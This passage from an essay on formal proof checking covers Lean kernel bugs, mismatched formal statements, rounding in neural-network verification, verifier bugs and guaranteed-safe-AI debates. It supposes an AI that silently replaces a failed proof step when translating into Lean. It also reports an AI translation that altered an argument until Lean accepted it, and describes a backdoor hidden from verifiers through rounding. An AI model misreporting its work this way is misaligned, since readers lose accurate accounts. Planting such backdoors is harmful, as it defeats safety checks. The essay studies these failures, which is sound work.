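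The bug came to light through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was produced with AI assistance and which Lean accepted.

Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. A definition in Lean can have a parameter that the rest of the definition never uses. In one situation the kernel dropped such a parameter without checking it, so a meaningless parameter could lead to a proof of a false statement. Any statement follows logically from a falsehood, so the kernel could then accept a proof of anything. Ordinary proofs would not have triggered the bug, because another part of Lean checks the parameter first. The false proof bypassed that part because its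 definition went straight to the kernel.

The proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the week-old version Kumar used had a different one, and the proof exploited both. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a short version of the false proof on 28 July.

Another kernel bug had surfaced days earlier. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). That bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, but the next release note, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), reports that the Collatz bug affected it.

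Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, drew a sceptical lesson from the episode. Systems such as Lean store a complete record of each proof, partly so that an independent program can check it, and this uses a lot of memory. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had found an error that a kernel missed, and he compared the practice to towing a spare car that also breaks down.

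Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence on the other side. An AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from anyone's real proof, so they don't fully address Paulson's point, but they suggest that a false proof usually has to get past each checker separately.

Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, but it relies on the consistency of ordinary set theory and on the official kernel, which checked the proof. A version in the programming language Rust guards against faults in the software that builds and runs con-leche.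 Checking a proof with several kernels is practical for most projects, but the current method doesn't scale to the largest, which now exceed 50 million lines.

Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in the function that Lean uses to cut up text. The flaw let a short, nonsensical "proof" of the theorem appear on screen with the blue ticks that indicate success. The next version of Lean fixed it.

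### Proving the intended statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only the statement it is given. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

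A more common problem is a correct proof of something other than the main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary from the same paper.

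Even the statement of a theorem can be hard to read. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the company Axiom proved the theorem from them. A mistake in one definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. A successful proof is weaker evidence when a mistake in the definitions could make the claim easier to prove.

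A formal definition of accuracy can fail to capture what we mean by accuracy. Suppose it counts a network as right whenever the correct answer's logit is at least as large as every other logit. A network whose weights are all zero gives every answer the same logit, so its accuracy would be 100%. Requiring the correct logit to be strictly larger fixes the mistake. Testing a definition on an obviously useless network is an easy way to catch such errors. Hales and colleagues did something similar when they proved basic facts about the terms in their statement of the Kepler conjecture, to show that the terms had their usual meanings.

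A valid formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying text is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI translating a written proof can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof of blowup with an external force does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but Lean has checked only the formal argument, not the written one. They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, though people can still check a particular translation.

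The distinction matters for networks because people may want the explanation as much as the bound. If an AI translated the argument Q into Lean and replaced a failed step without reporting it, the certified accuracy would be correct, but the published account of how the network works might not be.

### Real numbers and the numbers in a computer

Gross and colleagues presented Q as a written argument and ran C in ordinary numerical software, so a reader has to trust the argument, the program and the arithmetic. Lean could check the argument, and a formally verified program could carry out the computation. But the arithmetic raises a difficulty that the landmark proofs did not have, because a network in use is a computer program that rounds its numbers, whereas the balls in Kepler's conjecture have exact positions.

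Many networks run in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. At that precision, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the exact result needs a 25th digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but if the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. The order in which a computer adds up a long sum can depend on its hardware and on how many inputs it processes at once, so the same weights can produce slightly different logits on different machines.

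A proof can allow for this by requiring a slightly larger margin. In single precision, the error in a sum of n products is at most about n × 6×10⁻⁸ times the total size of the products. With 64 products whose sizes add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.0004. If rounding errors in the rest of the calculation were similarly small, it would be enough to certify an input only when the right answer leads by, say, 0.01. The rounding errors in C must also be covered, either by a similar allowance or by interval arithmetic.

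Verifiers that ignore rounding have certified networks that then failed. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard tested a supposedly exact verifier on image classifiers. They adjusted the brightness of images until the verifier could only just certify them, then found permitted changes to these images that made the real network give a wrong answer. The proof assumed exact real arithmetic, but the network rounded its calculations as it ran, so the certified robustness did not hold.

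An attacker can also exploit rounding. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks in which, as in the example above, rounding loses a small number when it is added to a huge one. They used this to hide a backdoor that an exact verifier missed. Tiny random changes to the weights defeat this attack, but the researchers expected others to be possible.

In Flyspeck, HOL Light produced the result of every calculation as a theorem, without using the computer's built-in floating-point arithmetic. A network certificate could use the same method for its own calculations, but it would still have to describe how the deployed network rounds numbers.

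### Checking the verifiers

Neural network verifiers are large programs written for speed, and they sometimes give wrong answers. In recent rounds of the verification competition, verifiers have lost 150 points for each wrong answer and earned 10 for each right one. The verifier NeuralSAT came fourth in 2023, which its developers attribute to bugs that made it report unsound results.

If a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. But the 2025 competition required no comparable evidence when a verifier claimed to have proved a property, so a false claim could go unnoticed unless another entrant found a counterexample.

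Xingjian Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to have known counterexamples that ordinary searches were unlikely to find. A verifier that certifies the property for one of these networks must be wrong. In late 2024, they reported that this test had exposed bugs in leading verifiers. Passing the test doesn't prove that a verifier is reliable, but the test covers cases that comparing verifiers would miss.

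A better solution is for verifiers to produce logs, as SAT solvers do. For example, the two-neuron network from an earlier section has a lead of 0.3 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), and the log has to prove that this is always positive. It splits the range at x = 0. When x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are zero, so a counterexample would require 0.3 ≤ 0, which is false. When x ≥ 0, a counterexample would require 0.3 + x ≤ 0, and adding −x ≤ 0 gives 0.3 ≤ 0 again. A checker only has to add up the inequalities and confirm that the cases cover the whole range.

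In 2022 Omri Isac and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to produce proofs of this form, with a list of multipliers for each case, as in the linear programs of the Kepler proof. The original checker, written in C++, used floating-point arithmetic. Remi Desmartin and colleagues have since written a checker in the proof assistant Imandra and proved it correct. The proof logs still grow with the number of cases.

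Proof assistants have begun to handle networks more directly. In 2026 Robert Joseph George, Anima Anandkumar and colleagues introduced TorchLean, which defines networks inside Lean, including their single-precision rounding, and can check bounds calculated by another program. This addresses the risk that the network in the proof differs from the one that runs. It does not tighten the bounds, so large networks remain out of reach for the reasons given in earlier sections.

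AI systems are now formalising entire fields of mathematics, so writing Q in Lean should no longer be a serious obstacle for small networks. The remaining work is to connect Q to a trustworthy run of C and to the network's actual arithmetic.

### Choosing the right property

No checker can verify that a certificate is about the right property or the right inputs. The certificate for the largest-number network assumes that every list is equally likely. If users mostly entered lists with two large numbers close together, the certificate would still be valid, but the certified accuracy would be a poor guide to how often the network was right for them.

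This problem is central to the debate about "guaranteed safe AI", a research programme that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024. They propose that an AI system should come with a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

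Supporters argue that writing a specification puts the difficult judgements where people can examine them. A specification can be far shorter than a network, so experts can criticise and improve it, as they can with Gonthier's 230 lines. It also doesn't have to capture everything people value. For example, a chemical plant controller could come with a guarantee that the pressure stays below a limit. A cautious world model could allow for a range of possible conditions instead of predicting exactly what will happen.

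Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such guarantees would be much weaker in practice than they sound. A proof is about symbols, and whether it applies to the physical world depends on a model that may be incomplete and measurements that may be wrong. For example, one could prove that a DNA synthesis machine's software refuses every sequence on a list of dangerous ones, but proving that the machine can never help to cause an epidemic would require a reliable model of human biology and of what its customers do. Dickson also doubted that AI would make the necessary modelling easy in time to help.

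AI has since made long formal proofs far easier to produce, which removes one practical objection to the programme, but it has not produced a formal definition of harm or a complete model of how a virus affects people. The case for guarantees is therefore strongest where engineers already have a good model and a measurable limit, and weakest for a general-purpose assistant whose users can ask for anything.

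Sometimes one can prove that two networks behave alike instead of defining what a good answer is. This is useful when someone compresses a network or replaces part of it, but the new network will have whatever faults the old one had.

### Questions to ask of a certificate

The answers in this table are for the cubic proof about the largest-number network.

| Question | Answer for the largest-number network |
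|---|---|
| Which inputs does the theorem cover, and how much does each count? | All 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, equally |
| How would a useless network score? | One that always answers 63 would be right on about 6% of lists |
| What does the bound leave open? | On average, 4.7% of lists are uncertified, although the networks are wrong on only about 0.08% |
| Who or what checks the general argument? | People reading a written proof |
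| Which software does the computation depend on? | Ordinary numerical software, with no small checker |
| Does the proof allow for rounding, both in its own computation and in the network? | No, the theorem concerns exact real numbers |
| How much work is it to repeat the computation? | About 2²⁵ operations, which an ordinary computer can do quickly |
| What happens if somebody changes the weights? | The written argument still applies, but the computation has to run again |
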